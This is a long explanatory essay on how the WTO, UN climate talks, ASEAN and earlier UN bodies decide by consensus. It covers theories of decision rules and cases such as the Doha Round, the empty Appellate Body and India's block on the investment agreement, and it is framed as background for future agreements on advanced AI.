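# Consensus decision-making in the WTO, the UN climate negotiations and ASEAN, and what it implies for agreements on advanced AI

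## What it means for states to decide by consensus

Consensus decision-making means adopting a text without a vote when no member present formally objects. Most large organisations of states work this way most of the time. Even in the UN General Assembly, where a majority could outvote the rest, roughly 80 per cent of resolutions pass by consensus, according to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run mock UN conferences. The World Trade Organization, the yearly conferences under the UN climate convention, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations make almost all their decisions by consensus. Governments that want a worldwide agreement on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and those that will follow them, will probably have to negotiate in the same way, so the record of these three bodies is relevant to them.

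### The three bodies

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had 166 members in 2025 (Wolfe and Ungphakorn, *Trade, Law and Development*, 2025). A few members are not states, including Hong Kong and the European Union, whose member countries also belong separately. Members negotiate binding rules on matters such as import duties, farm subsidies and how long patents last. Their ministers meet at least once every two years, and between meetings their ambassadors act for them in the General Council in Geneva. The WTO inherited consensus decision-making from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded it. Members may vote when consensus fails (South Centre, *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making*, 2026), but they do not use that power.

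The climate talks take place under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which has 198 parties, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The parties meet each year as the Conference of the Parties, or COP, to settle how the convention works in practice, including what each country must report and how climate funds operate. They also negotiated the Paris Agreement of 2015 at the COP. They decide by consensus partly because they have never managed to adopt a general rule on voting.

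The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is far smaller. Five governments founded it in 1967, and it has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its leaders and ministers decide on regional trade, common positions towards outside powers and how to respond to crises in member countries. Consensus there grew out of the founders' habit of consulting informally, and the members did not write it into a treaty until 2007, in Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter.

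### No formal objection

The most exact definition of consensus is in footnote 1 to Article IX:1 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (1994). In that article, governments agreed to continue deciding by consensus, as they had under GATT. Under the footnote, a body has decided by consensus if "no Member, present at the meeting when the decision is taken ...". The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) had already defined consensus similarly, as "the absence of any formal objection", for certain decisions about mining the deep ocean floor.

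Naidu's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026), a note for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, identifies three conditions for consensus in the WTO footnote. A WTO body must be meeting, members must be present, and none of those present may formally object. In February 2026 the chair of the WTO's talks on fisheries subsidies proposed to send a draft decision to ministers unless members indicated otherwise by 2 March. This would have bypassed the first condition. Without a meeting, members would have had no chance to take the floor or put a position on record before the draft went forward. They protested, and the chair began to reconsider.

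The definition of a formal objection is less clear. At a General Council meeting in December 2025, the chair invited members to endorse an "overall assessment" of the preparations for the next ministerial conference, and the Council "so agreed". The American delegate immediately objected, "we did not agree to anything". The chair replied that members had endorsed only the general focus of the work. The chair did not treat the intervention as a formal objection and carried on with the preparations. Naidu worries that someone may later cite "so agreed" as proof that members supported arrangements nobody had put up for decision. The episode also suggests that a delegate who wants to stop a text has to say so plainly, and before the chair brings down the gavel.

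### How consensus differs from unanimity and from a vote

Suppose ten states are considering a text. Seven favour it, two dislike it but stay silent, and one is absent. The chair asks whether anyone objects, hears no objection and declares the text adopted by consensus. The decision is not unanimous, because unanimity among all ten members would require ten votes in favour.

If the chair had called a vote, the two silent states would have had to vote or abstain. If both voted no, the text would still pass by seven to two, well above a two-thirds majority. If both abstained, it would pass by seven to zero, which is unanimous among the states voting but not among all the members. But if one of the two says "I object" when the chair asks, there is no consensus, even though support for the text is unchanged and any ordinary majority rule would carry it. Consensus can therefore exist with less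 active support than unanimity needs, but a single objection can block it even when a majority vote would pass the text.

The WTO's founding treaty uses both consensus and unanimous acceptance. Members can take an ordinary decision by consensus even if half of them say nothing. An amendment to Article IX, which covers decision-making, takes effect only once every member has accepted it, so a government that does nothing blocks it just as one that refuses does.

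People also use "consensus" more loosely, to mean that nearly everyone agrees and the few holdouts seem not to matter. Under the WTO's definition, any one member can block consensus if it is present and objects. The effect of an objection varies between bodies. If 192 members of the UN General Assembly accept a resolution and one asks for a vote, consensus is lost, but the Assembly then votes and the resolution passes. In a body that does not vote, the text fails.

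### Where the practice came from

Wolfe and Ungphakorn describe consensus at the GATT as a practice that evolved over decades before governments wrote it into the WTO's treaty in 1994. The early history of consensus at the United Nations is easier to date and includes a dispute about money.

By 1964 some states had refused to pay their share of the UN's peacekeeping operations in the Middle East and the Congo. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member whose arrears reach two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union, France and about a dozen others faced that penalty, as NZPA-Reuter's *Non-Paying U.N. Members Absolved* reported in 1965. Delegates avoided voting because any vote would have forced the Assembly to rule on who was entitled to take part. In the UN General Assembly's *Statement by the Secretary-General*, U Thant recalled the understanding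 of 1 December 1964 that nobody would raise an issue during the general debate that the Assembly could not settle without objection. The Assembly continued to avoid votes after the debate. A United Nations table of the session's resolutions has fourteen entries, all marked "without vote". They include substantive decisions, such as the creation of a permanent UN trade and development body and the extension of the agency for Palestinian refugees.

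On 16 February 1965, Albania's delegate asked for a roll-call vote on returning the UN General Assembly to its normal rules. Two days later, at the *1330th Plenary Meeting* (1965), the Assembly's president, Alex Quaison-Sackey of Ghana, announced a consensus against reopening the question. Albania was objecting as he spoke, so he was using "consensus" in its loose sense. The Albanian delegate challenged the ruling, and the rules required an immediate vote on the challenge. This was the session's first vote, and it decided whether the Assembly would continue without voting. The Assembly upheld the president's ruling by 97 votes to 2, with 13 abstentions. Only Mauritania sided with Albania.

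The Assembly ended the dispute that September, again without a formal vote, by sparing the non-payers the penalty. Under the terms given in a United Nations record of the settlement, the Assembly would return to its ordinary rules of procedure and nobody would invoke Article 19 over the disputed operations. Consensus had let the Assembly avoid a question that might have broken it, but this had meant taking up almost nothing contentious for a whole session. Mauritania's delegate blamed the two greatest powers for paralysing the organisation, and Mali's delegate called the president's handling of Albania's motion a dangerous precedent.

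Governments had a more constructive aim at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982). They wanted one treaty for the whole ocean that nearly every state would join. The record of the United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973) reproduces the "gentleman's agreement" on procedure that the General Assembly recorded in November 1973. Delegates should make every effort to agree on matters of substance by consensus, with "no voting on such matters until all efforts at consensus have been exhausted". Kenya's delegate said straight away that he did not take this to mean unanimous agreement on every point.

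The delegates could not reach consensus on their own rules of procedure. They gave themselves until 27 June 1974 and agreed to vote if they had failed by then. The American delegate feared that the conference was resigning itself to voting, and warned that votes on matters of fundamental disagreement would harm its work. But the conference's president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, expected the deadline to push delegates towards agreement.

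Rule 37 of the conference's rules allowed a vote on a matter of substance only after the conference determined that all efforts to reach general agreement had been exhausted. A United Nations record from the conference's final stage shows the president still reminding delegates of this. Delegates adopted the convention by vote in April 1982, with 130 in favor, 4 against and 17 abstentions. The gentleman's agreement, which never ruled out voting, had delayed it for more than eight years.

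The negotiators used consensus sparingly in the convention itself. The 1982 text required varying majorities for most decisions in the Council of the International Seabed Authority, the body they created to regulate deep-sea mining. It kept consensus for a few sensitive decisions, such as how to share the income from mining and how to protect developing countries from its economic effects. When a proposal needed consensus, the Council's president had fourteen days to find out whether anyone would formally object. If so, the president had three more days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine members to find a version that everyone could let pass. If the committee failed, it had to set out the grounds for the opposition in its report.

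### Adopting a text and agreeing to be bound by it

A government that allows a treaty text to be adopted has not yet agreed to be bound by it. Adoption fixes the wording. Signature normally signals that a state intends to join, and ratification, often after a vote in its parliament, makes the treaty binding on it. These steps can be months or years apart, and a state may stop at any point. Governments adopted the climate convention in New York in May 1992 and opened it for signature in Rio de Janeiro the following month, and the United States ratified it later that year, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal. A state can also withdraw after ratifying. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 that it was leaving the convention, but it remains a party until its departure takes effect one year later, according to the United Nations' depositary notice *United States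 of America* (2026).

The same separation exists inside the WTO. When ministers want to amend an agreement, they first seek consensus on submitting the amendment to members for acceptance. An amendment that changes members' rights and obligations usually takes effect once two thirds of the members have accepted it, and only for those that have. So if a trade minister stays silent at the conference but the country's parliament later rejects the amendment, the country is not bound.

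Many decisions give governments no second chance to refuse. When a COP settles a reporting format or WTO ministers adopt a work programme, nobody signs or ratifies anything afterwards, so governments consent only by not objecting in the room. We would expect them to object more readily in those cases, but the stakes are often lower too. A General Assembly resolution, for example, is only a recommendation.

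### What an unhappy state can do

The mildest course for a state that disagrees is to say nothing. At the General Assembly meeting of February 1965, Ethiopia's delegate described having done this. He would have preferred the Assembly to work normally, but when the president asked for objections to the no-vote procedure, "we kept quiet, we registered no objection". He accepted that the president had been right to take that as agreement.

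A state can also let the text pass and put its disagreement on record. *Elaborating the Concept of Consensus* (2025), by the World Federation of United Nations Associations, describes how UN delegates do this in an explanation of position after the adoption, where they may dissociate their government from particular paragraphs. Brazil took this course in 1965. Its delegate had not objected to the no-vote procedure, but entered a "formal reservation" that the procedure fitted neither the letter nor the spirit of the Charter. Such a reservation is a political statement, unlike a reservation to a treaty, by which a state joins the treaty but excludes or alters the legal effect of certain provisions for itself. Recording disagreement leaves the adopted text unchanged, but it gives the government something to show critics at home and to cite when the subject comes up again.

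A state can go further by not signing a declaration or not ratifying a treaty, leaving the others to go ahead without it. This works only where a text applies just to those who join. A decision on the WTO's budget or a COP's agenda applies to every member, so a government that strongly objects must either block it or accept it.

A state blocks a decision by formally objecting, which prevents consensus. Albania objected in the UN General Assembly in 1965 and lost, because the Assembly had voting rules and 97 members were willing to use them. WTO members refuse to vote, and the parties at the UN climate COPs have never agreed on how to. The other states then have to persuade the objector, change the text or go without a decision, unless the chair is prepared to declare consensus despite the objection.

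## Why states keep a rule that lets any of them block

Governments often give each other a veto that no treaty requires. WTO members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995, and they soon came to regard the vote as a mistake because they already had a consensus. In 1999 they deadlocked over the next director-general, a choice that changes no government's obligations, but still refused to vote because they feared setting a precedent for bigger issues, according to Wolfe and Ungphakorn. In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz (2006) use a database of environmental treaties to report that the formal rules prescribe unanimity or consensus in 47 per cent of cases, but that states use one or the other in 79 per cent.

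### Consent and compliance

One argument for the veto is based on sovereignty. No authority above states can force them to carry out a decision, and a government often needs its parliament to pass a law before it can comply with a WTO agreement. A minister outvoted in Geneva would have little chance of getting that law passed. Governments therefore want to be able to block agreements they could not carry out. A 1994 US law makes it a national objective to keep the WTO deciding by consensus.

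But a sovereign state can agree in advance that others may sometimes outvote it, as members of the European Union have done for much of the business of their Council of Ministers. The argument from sovereignty is weaker for treaties, which a government can still decline to ratify, than for decisions that bind every member at once. It also does little to explain why WTO members would not vote on a director-general.

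The other, practical argument for consensus is that states are more likely to carry out decisions they have accepted. Wolfe and Ungphakorn imagine a WTO vote requiring the United States to repeal its farm law, or Japan to open its rice market fully. They expect that the losing government would ignore the vote, and that the trading system would break down if this became common. Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body (its court of appeal), also doubts that a minority would comply with majority decisions against its vital interests (*In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, 2025).

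Maggi and Morelli (2003) model this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*. A group of states faces a series of proposals for joint action, and each action works only if every state takes part. In their two-state example, the action brings each state a benefit of 1, but one state bears a burden of 0.5 and the other a burden of 1.2. Acting together leaves the first state 0.5 better off and the second 0.2 worse off, a combined gain of 0.3. Before they know who will bear the larger burden, both would like a rule under which one state's support is enough to approve the action. Once the second state learns its burden, however, it is 0.2 better off staying out, and nobody can force it to join. It will comply only if it expects future cooperation to be worth more than 0.2.

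In Maggi and Morelli's model, majority voting works when governments are stable and the organisation decides often, because both lead states to give more weight to the future. Otherwise, unanimity is the best rule that states will obey. For cases in between, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes issues and majority voting on the rest. Like-minded states can sustain majority voting more easily, presumably because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. The model also predicts that organisations using unanimity will tend to be smaller, which fits ASEAN but not the WTO or the climate convention. The model assumes that all states are alike before an issue comes up, so it leaves out differences in power.

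Consent does not guarantee compliance. The United States accepted its tariff ceilings by consensus, but Wolfe and Ungphakorn judge that its 2025 tariff increases probably violate them. States that do comply with a consensus decision may do so because it requires them to change little.

### Protection for small states

In a 2024 paper to the WTO, the African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific Group argued that consensus gives every member an equal say, whatever its power or level of development, and especially protects the smallest and poorest. A government that can refuse any text has less reason to fear what larger members might impose on it.

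There is some evidence that weak states look for this kind of insurance. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organisations created between 1945 and 2014. They found that organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote were more likely to have clauses allowing members to leave than those that decide unanimously. This is consistent with states accepting a right to leave in place of a veto, though the pattern alone cannot prove this was their motive.

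Small states would not necessarily lose if the WTO voted, because each member would have one vote and most members are developing countries. In November 2020 a group of academics and activists urged members to use a three-quarters vote to waive intellectual property rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. They argued that consensus was allowing rich countries to veto a measure the majority needed. Small states have more to fear from weighted voting like the International Monetary Fund's, which gives the largest contributors the most votes.

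The veto also protects states unequally, because some can use it more easily than others. A large importer can threaten a small objector's exports or offer it something in return for silence, but a small state can do little to a large objector. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) calls consensus at the GATT and WTO "organized hypocrisy", because members keep up the principle of equality while power outside the rules shapes the result. Wolfe and Ungphakorn call the two groups' claim naive. By April 2025 the United States had blocked the appointment of Appellate Body judges 86 times, although 130 members had proposed it. Small states usually block in groups, because twenty governments are harder to punish than one.

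Voting would not remove this inequality. A large state could put pressure on small states before a vote, as it now does before a consensus, and could refuse to comply if it lost. The veto protects small states less than its defenders say, but those states would not necessarily be safer without it.

### Two costs of any decision rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) treats the choice of a decision rule as a trade-off between two costs. The chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions" describes a group of N people choosing how many members, K, must agree before the group acts. The members don't yet know which side of future decisions they will be on.

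Suppose a decision needs the agreement of K out of N members. The external cost, C(K), is the harm a member expects from decisions taken against its interests. It falls as K rises, because fewer unwelcome proposals can pass, and reaches zero when all N must agree, because no member will consent to a decision that harms it unless it is compensated. The decision-making cost, D(K), is the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and it rises with K. The best rule sets K where C(K) + D(K) is lowest.

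The decision-making cost rises most steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much for its support, the others can turn to someone else. When everyone must agree, no member can be replaced, so each can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in return for its consent. A member that does this is called a hold-out. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where the owners of a fifth of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from 80 per cent of owners is much easier than getting it from all of them, because no single owner can hold out.

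Requiring near-unanimity can still be rational when a member fears very severe harm. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a decision that could take away someone's property, and governments often see limits on their sovereignty similarly. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, they conclude that only the time and effort of reaching decisions can justify requiring less than unanimous consent.

Whether unanimity is worth having depends on how harmful it is to do nothing, so this is not a general case for the veto. A low-lying country can block a climate agreement but not the emissions that raise the sea, and it still suffers the harm if talks fail. Buchanan and Tullock count bargains that never happen as part of the decision-making cost, which they think could approach infinity in large groups.

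Research on actual organisations supports the claim that consensus slows decisions. In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) measured how much policy different organisations produce, and found that those whose members pool their authority by letting majorities decide produce more. But they measured output, and an organisation can produce many decisions that its members ignore. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) surveyed the main voting systems and found all of them unsatisfactory. They blame this more on the difficulty of designing a rule that is both efficient and protective than on the great powers.

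### How size changes the odds

Suppose each member of an organisation has a 1 per cent chance of blocking any text, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody blocks is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of members. That is about 90 per cent for ASEAN, with 11 members, and about 19 per cent for the WTO, with 166. For the WTO to match ASEAN's rate, each of its members would have to block only about one text in 1,500.

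States do not decide independently, however. Governments with similar economies tend to object to the same texts, so their objections fall on fewer texts and failure is less likely for any given rate of individual objections. If the 166 members acted as 20 blocs, each with a 1 per cent chance of blocking, the failure rate would drop to 18 per cent. If they all objected to the same texts, it would be 1 per cent. When interests conflict, so that every change that satisfies one government upsets another, the objections are spread over more texts, and 166 members that each object to 1 per cent of texts could together block all of them.

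Bargaining can make agreement more likely, because negotiators can rewrite a text before anyone objects, or less likely, because a state that could accept the text may threaten to block it to gain something. Social pressure mostly favours agreement, since a lone objector faces everyone else's irritation. That pressure weakens once a large state has objected and others can follow it. India was alone when it blocked an investment agreement at the WTO in early 2024, but South Africa and Türkiye later joined its objection.

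### The least willing state

The need for everyone's consent also affects the content of texts that pass. The political scientist Arild Underdal stated the best-known version of this claim in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. His "law of the least ambitious program" holds that where states can regulate something only by agreement among all the significant parties, and consider the regulation purely on its own merits, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the ...". Underdal assumed that states act rationally and care only about their own gains and losses. In 1998 he added that only states whose participation is indispensable have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, took effect after the United States had rejected it, so even a superpower may not be indispensable.

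To see how the law works, suppose five equally large states, A to E, are negotiating a common percentage cut in a pollutant. They prefer cuts of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent respectively, and there is currently no cut. Each state accepts any cut that is closer to its preferred figure than zero is, which means any cut below twice that figure. A will therefore accept a cut of just under 10 percent, B just under 40 and C just under 80, while D and E would go further.

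If all five must agree, the largest cut that can pass is just under 10. If four are enough, the others can outvote A and pass a cut of just under 40. If three are enough, C, D and E can pass a cut of just under 80. One reluctant state therefore keeps the cut at about a quarter of what the other four would accept.

The result also depends on who makes the proposals and in what order, as Hovi and Sprinz point out for unanimous votes in general. Suppose the only texts proposed are cuts of 5 and 9, and all five states prefer either one to no agreement. If the chair puts 9 to the group first, A can safely object, knowing that the others will then accept 5. If the chair puts 5 first, E can object and wait for 9.

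### Paying for consent

Underdal recognised that other states can sometimes move a reluctant one with arguments, pressure or side payments, meaning money or other benefits in return for consent. Suppose each point between the agreed cut and a state's preferred cut costs that state $1 million. A cut of 20 would leave A $10 million worse off than no cut. B, C, D and E would each gain $20 million, compared with about $10 million from a cut of just under 10. If each of them pays A slightly more than $2.5 million, all five are better off than with no agreement, and the cut of 20 can pass by consensus. Larger payments could raise the cut to 40, where the five states' combined gain is greatest.

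The same figures show why hold-outs are a problem. A needs only $10 million to make up its loss, but moving from a cut of 10 to a cut of 20 is worth about $40 million to the other four together. A therefore has a reason to exaggerate its loss and ask for nearly $40 million. Each of the others also has a reason to let the rest pay, so the talks can fail even though some bargain would benefit everyone. A demand for payment is not always extortion, since A does lose from the larger cut, but other governments cannot easily tell how much it loses.

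States more often win consent by offering concessions on another subject, a practice called issue linkage. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–1994), countries that wanted intellectual property rules accepted lower barriers to textile imports in return. Linkage helps more governments gain from a deal, but it also lets a state block one agreement to win concessions on another. In 2014 India held up a WTO agreement on customs procedures, although it did not object to the text, because it wanted better terms for its subsidised public food stocks. It had accepted a deal on those stocks the year before, and the other members revised that deal.

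Governments can sometimes get a blocking state to agree without paying it. In the 1980s, European negotiations on pollution from large power plants required unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, which left Britain isolated, and it gave way.

### When outvoted states do not comply

The larger cuts in the five-state example depend on outvoted states complying. If those states do nothing, the average cut across all five falls as follows.

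| States that must agree | Largest cut that can pass | Average cut if outvoted states do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All five | just under 10 | just under 10 |
| Any four | just under 40 | just under 32 |
| Any three | just under 80 | just under 48 |

Non-compliance makes voting less valuable here, but voting still achieves more than consensus. The average cut of 48 is fragile, though, because C only barely prefers a cut of nearly 80 to no cut. If C saw A and B do nothing, it might drop out, and the average would fall to 32.

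Consensus works better than majority voting when an action succeeds only if everyone takes part, as in Maggi and Morelli's main model. Their example is a group of countries that trade freely with one another and decide to raise their common tariff on outside goods. If one member keeps the old tariff, imports can enter there and move on to the rest. A small increase that everyone accepts can therefore achieve more than a large one passed by majority vote, which may have no effect. Side payments can help majority voting as well as consensus, because outvoted states are more likely to comply if they are paid.

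### The status quo wins by default

When talks under a consensus rule fail, the existing policy usually continues. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this a "joint-decision trap" in 1988, after studying West German federalism and the European Community. A policy may suit all the members when they adopt it and become less suitable as circumstances change, but they cannot replace it while even one member still prefers it.

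The power to block can also help states that want more cooperation. Once governments have adopted a strong measure by consensus, its keenest supporter can stop the others from weakening it. In 1996 and 1997, Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the effects of rulings by the European Court of Justice. Changing the treaty required unanimity, which they could not get, so the Court kept its powers. Hovi and Sprinz conclude that the rule favours existing arrangements, whether weak or strong.

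Wolfe and Ungphakorn note that almost every proposal for dealing with blocked consensus at the WTO would also need consensus, so a government that wants to keep its veto can use it to block such proposals.

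## How one member can stop a decision at the WTO

One member can block most WTO decisions because the members habitually choose not to vote, even though the founding treaty lets them vote on nearly everything once consensus has failed. The treaty allows no vote on a few questions, including who sits on the Appellate Body and whether a plurilateral agreement, which binds only the members that join it, can become part of WTO law. Both of these questions have led to deadlocks lasting years.

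### When the treaty allows a vote

When consensus fails, Article IX:1 of the WTO treaty gives each member one vote, and a majority of the votes cast decides the matter. The European Union has as many votes as it has member countries in the WTO. The older GATT treaty mentioned only voting, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005), so the negotiators of 1994 added consensus to the written rules.

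More important decisions need larger majorities. Most of these majorities are shares of the whole membership, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

| Decision | What is enough if consensus fails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half of the votes cast |
| Binding interpretation of a WTO agreement | Three quarters of all members (125 of 166) |
| Waiver, releasing a member from an obligation for a limited time | Three quarters of all members, after up to 90 days of seeking consensus |
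| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | Two thirds of all members (111 of 166), normally after 90 days |
| Admitting a new member | Two thirds of all members |
| Adding a plurilateral agreement to the treaty | Nothing: consensus only |
| Appointing Appellate Body judges | Nothing: consensus only |

The article on new members does not mention consensus, and members followed it literally when they voted to admit Ecuador in August 1995. Three months later, the General Council decided to seek consensus first on every waiver and accession, and to vote only if that failed (WTO, 1995). Any member could ask for a vote, and members still have that right, though trade diplomats often treat the decision as the moment the WTO gave up voting. Members with an objection needed to attend the meeting, because the Council would assume that absent members had none. The Council admitted Grenada, Papua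 New Guinea, Qatar, and Saint Kitts and Nevis under the new procedure on the day it was adopted.

Under Article X:9, ministers may add an agreement to Annex 4, the list of plurilateral agreements that count as WTO law, "exclusively by consensus". The word "exclusively" rules out a vote when consensus fails, but it does not appear in the sentence on deleting an agreement from the list. Changing Article X:9 would be even harder than using it. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, points out that two thirds of members could submit an amendment to the membership, but every member would have to accept it, as with a change to Article IX. Three quarters of members could not reinterpret the article either, because the treaty forbids interpretations that undermine the amendment rules.

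The negotiators reversed the consensus rule for rulings in trade disputes. Under GATT, a ruling took effect only if every government let it pass, including the one that had lost, and losers sometimes blocked rulings. Since 1995 the Dispute Settlement Body, which is the General Council meeting under another name, has adopted each ruling unless there is a consensus against it. Any member can get a ruling adopted by objecting to its rejection, and the winner always has a reason to object. Members have never rejected a ruling. The same reverse rule applies when a government asks for a panel to hear its complaint, but the agenda still needs ordinary consensus, so one member can block a panel by refusing to adopt the agenda. Van den Bossche describes how the United States did this before a meeting at which Venezuela was due to get a panel on American sanctions. The meeting could not take place,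 and Venezuela did not get its panel.

### The Doha Round

A single objection does more damage when other decisions depend on the one it stops. Ministers launched the Doha Round in November 2001, with an agenda that ran from farm subsidies to industrial tariffs and services. They made it a single undertaking, which meant that no part was agreed until every member had agreed to the whole. Members could then trade concessions across subjects, as in the Uruguay Round, but a block on one subject held up all of them. If a round covered 20 subjects and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of agreement, the chance of agreeing on all 20 would be about 36 per cent.

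The first collapse came at the ministerial conference in Cancún in September 2003. The European Union, Japan and South Korea wanted to open talks on investment, competition policy, government purchasing and customs procedures. Ministers had agreed in Doha that these talks would need "explicit consensus" in Cancún, and India had obtained a statement from the Doha chair that any member could use this condition to hold the talks back. A large group of African and other poor countries refused to start them. On the last day the European Union offered to give up some of the four subjects, but South Korea still wanted them all and the African countries would accept none. The chair, Luis Ernesto Derbez of Mexico, closed the conference before ministers had settled farm subsidies, which most of them cared about far more. The refusal still worked, and in 2004 members dropped three of the four subjects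 from the round, keeping only customs procedures.

In July 2008 ministers from a few dozen members spent nine days in Geneva trying to settle the outlines of a deal on farm and industrial trade. Pascal Lamy, then director-general, said afterwards that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm duties temporarily when imports surged. Under Lamy's compromise, a country could raise a duty above its existing ceiling only if imports of the product had risen 40 per cent above their recent average. India, with support from China and other countries with many small farmers, wanted a much lower threshold. The United States feared that this would penalise ordinary growth in trade.

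No member formally objected in Geneva, because no text was put to a formal meeting of the whole membership. Ministers stopped when they could see that a text would fail. Most vetoes at the WTO work this way, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Some negotiators suspected that the safeguard was a convenient place to stop, since the United States had not yet had to make an offer on cotton. Because of the single undertaking, the failure to agree on the nineteenth topic also prevented a deal on the 18 topics.

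Members then tried to make a separate deal on the parts they could agree on. At Bali in December 2013 they approved an agreement on customs procedures, the Trade Facilitation Agreement. They also promised not to bring disputes over public food stocks like India's while negotiators worked out a permanent solution, which they were supposed to finish by 2017. The General Council still had to adopt a protocol adding the customs agreement to the WTO treaty by 31 July 2014. India refused to agree to the protocol because it feared that the promise on food stocks would run out with no solution in place, and it wanted to reopen that part of the deal.

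India reached a settlement with the United States in November 2014. On 27 November the General Council confirmed that the promise would last until members adopted a permanent solution, and adopted the protocol at the same meeting. The customs agreement took effect in February 2017, after two thirds of members had accepted it. By blocking the protocol, India delayed it by about four months and gained protection with no end date. This may also have made a permanent solution less urgent, at least for India. Members still haven't adopted one, and the chair of the farm talks has planned another session on food stocks for January 2027, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

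At the Nairobi conference in December 2015, ministers could not agree on whether to continue the Doha Round. The United States and several other rich members wanted new approaches, while India and most African countries insisted on the old mandate. Both reaffirming the round and ending it required consensus, so the ministers adopted, by consensus, a declaration recording that many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and that others did not. They also banned subsidies on farm exports. According to the Brazilian government's summary, developed countries had to stop at once and developing countries within three years, with a few exceptions. Members were able to agree on export subsidies once they stopped requiring agreement on the other subjects first. But they had not formally closed the round, and India later relied on that.

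### The empty Appellate Body

The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, should have seven judges who serve four-year terms, and three of them hear each case. The Dispute Settlement Body appoints them by consensus, and a footnote to Article IX rules out the vote that is ordinarily available when consensus fails. From 2017 the United States refused to let the selection of new judges begin. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020.

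American governments of both parties have complained that the judges created obligations members had never negotiated, treated their own past rulings as binding precedent and routinely overran a 90-day limit. In 2019 other members drafted a General Council decision restating the limits on the judges' powers. The United States rejected it, saying that the existing rules were already clear and that new wording would achieve little until members understood why the judges had ignored them.

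The reverse rule no longer works as intended because the appeals court has no judges. The Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can hold up the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Some members have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead. By using its own veto, the United States has in effect let any others block rulings against them, much as they could under GATT before 1995.

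The proposal to restart appointments has 130 members behind it, but Van den Bossche notes that the European Union also spoke for its 27 member countries, which brings the total to 157 of 166. He calls the American block an abuse, though as a former chair of the Appellate Body he is not neutral. Many members also argue that the block is unlawful, because under the dispute rules vacancies "shall be filled as they arise". Some trade lawyers have proposed that the General Council fill the seats by vote, but members have not tried this. The footnote to Article IX makes such a vote hard to defend, and the United States probably would not obey judges appointed that way.

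### India and the investment agreement

India has been blocking an agreement that it would not have to join. The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement commits its participants to publish their rules for foreign investors and to simplify permits and other paperwork. It does not open markets or let investors sue governments. In February 2024 its 126 participants, 90 of them developing countries, asked ministers to add it to Annex 4, and India refused. *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, from the Canadian-based research institute IISD, reports that there were 129 participants by March 2026, when Türkiye withdrew its objection, leaving India as the only objector. The 129 participants are more than enough for any special majority in the treaty, but Article X:9 does not allow a vote on adding an agreement to Annex 4.

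India argues that a group of members cannot negotiate on a new issue in the WTO without the agreement of all members and then ask for a place in the treaty. When members dropped investment after Cancún, they decided that no work towards negotiating on it would take place in the WTO during the Doha Round, which they have never ended. In Nairobi they added that multilateral talks on any new issue would need the agreement of all members. India also maintains that investment is not a trade matter and so falls outside Article X:9, which is about adding a "trade agreement". Behind these arguments is a worry that groups of members could bring in one subject after another while old promises on farming stay unfulfilled. Van den Bossche notes that India has refused to approve talks on new issues until members deal with the Doha ones.

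The supporters reply that Article X:9 requires the parties to make a request and obtain consensus, but not to get permission before negotiating. They read the 2004 decision as barring only negotiations among the whole membership, on much broader investment rules than theirs. They also point to Article II:3, under which a plurilateral agreement creates no obligations for members outside it. In their view, India is using a veto meant for vital national interests against a text that would not harm it.

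India's claim about the mandate seems the weaker part of its case, since Article X:9 sets no condition on how an agreement came about. But India does not need to win that argument, because the article sets no condition on objections either, and a member may refuse for any reason or none. The supporters are in effect asking India to show restraint. India would lose some bargaining power over farming, which is a real interest even if it has little to do with investment permits, so it is less clear than the supporters suggest that India would lose nothing by agreeing.

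Opinion among developing countries is less settled than their groups' statements imply. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) observes that two thirds of the members of the African, Caribbean and Pacific group belong to the investment agreement, although the group has nothing positive to say about plurilateral agreements in general. India itself proposed safeguards for such agreements in September 2026, which might mean it would accept some of them on conditions. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether India is softening its position.

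### Yaoundé and the lapse of the e-commerce moratorium

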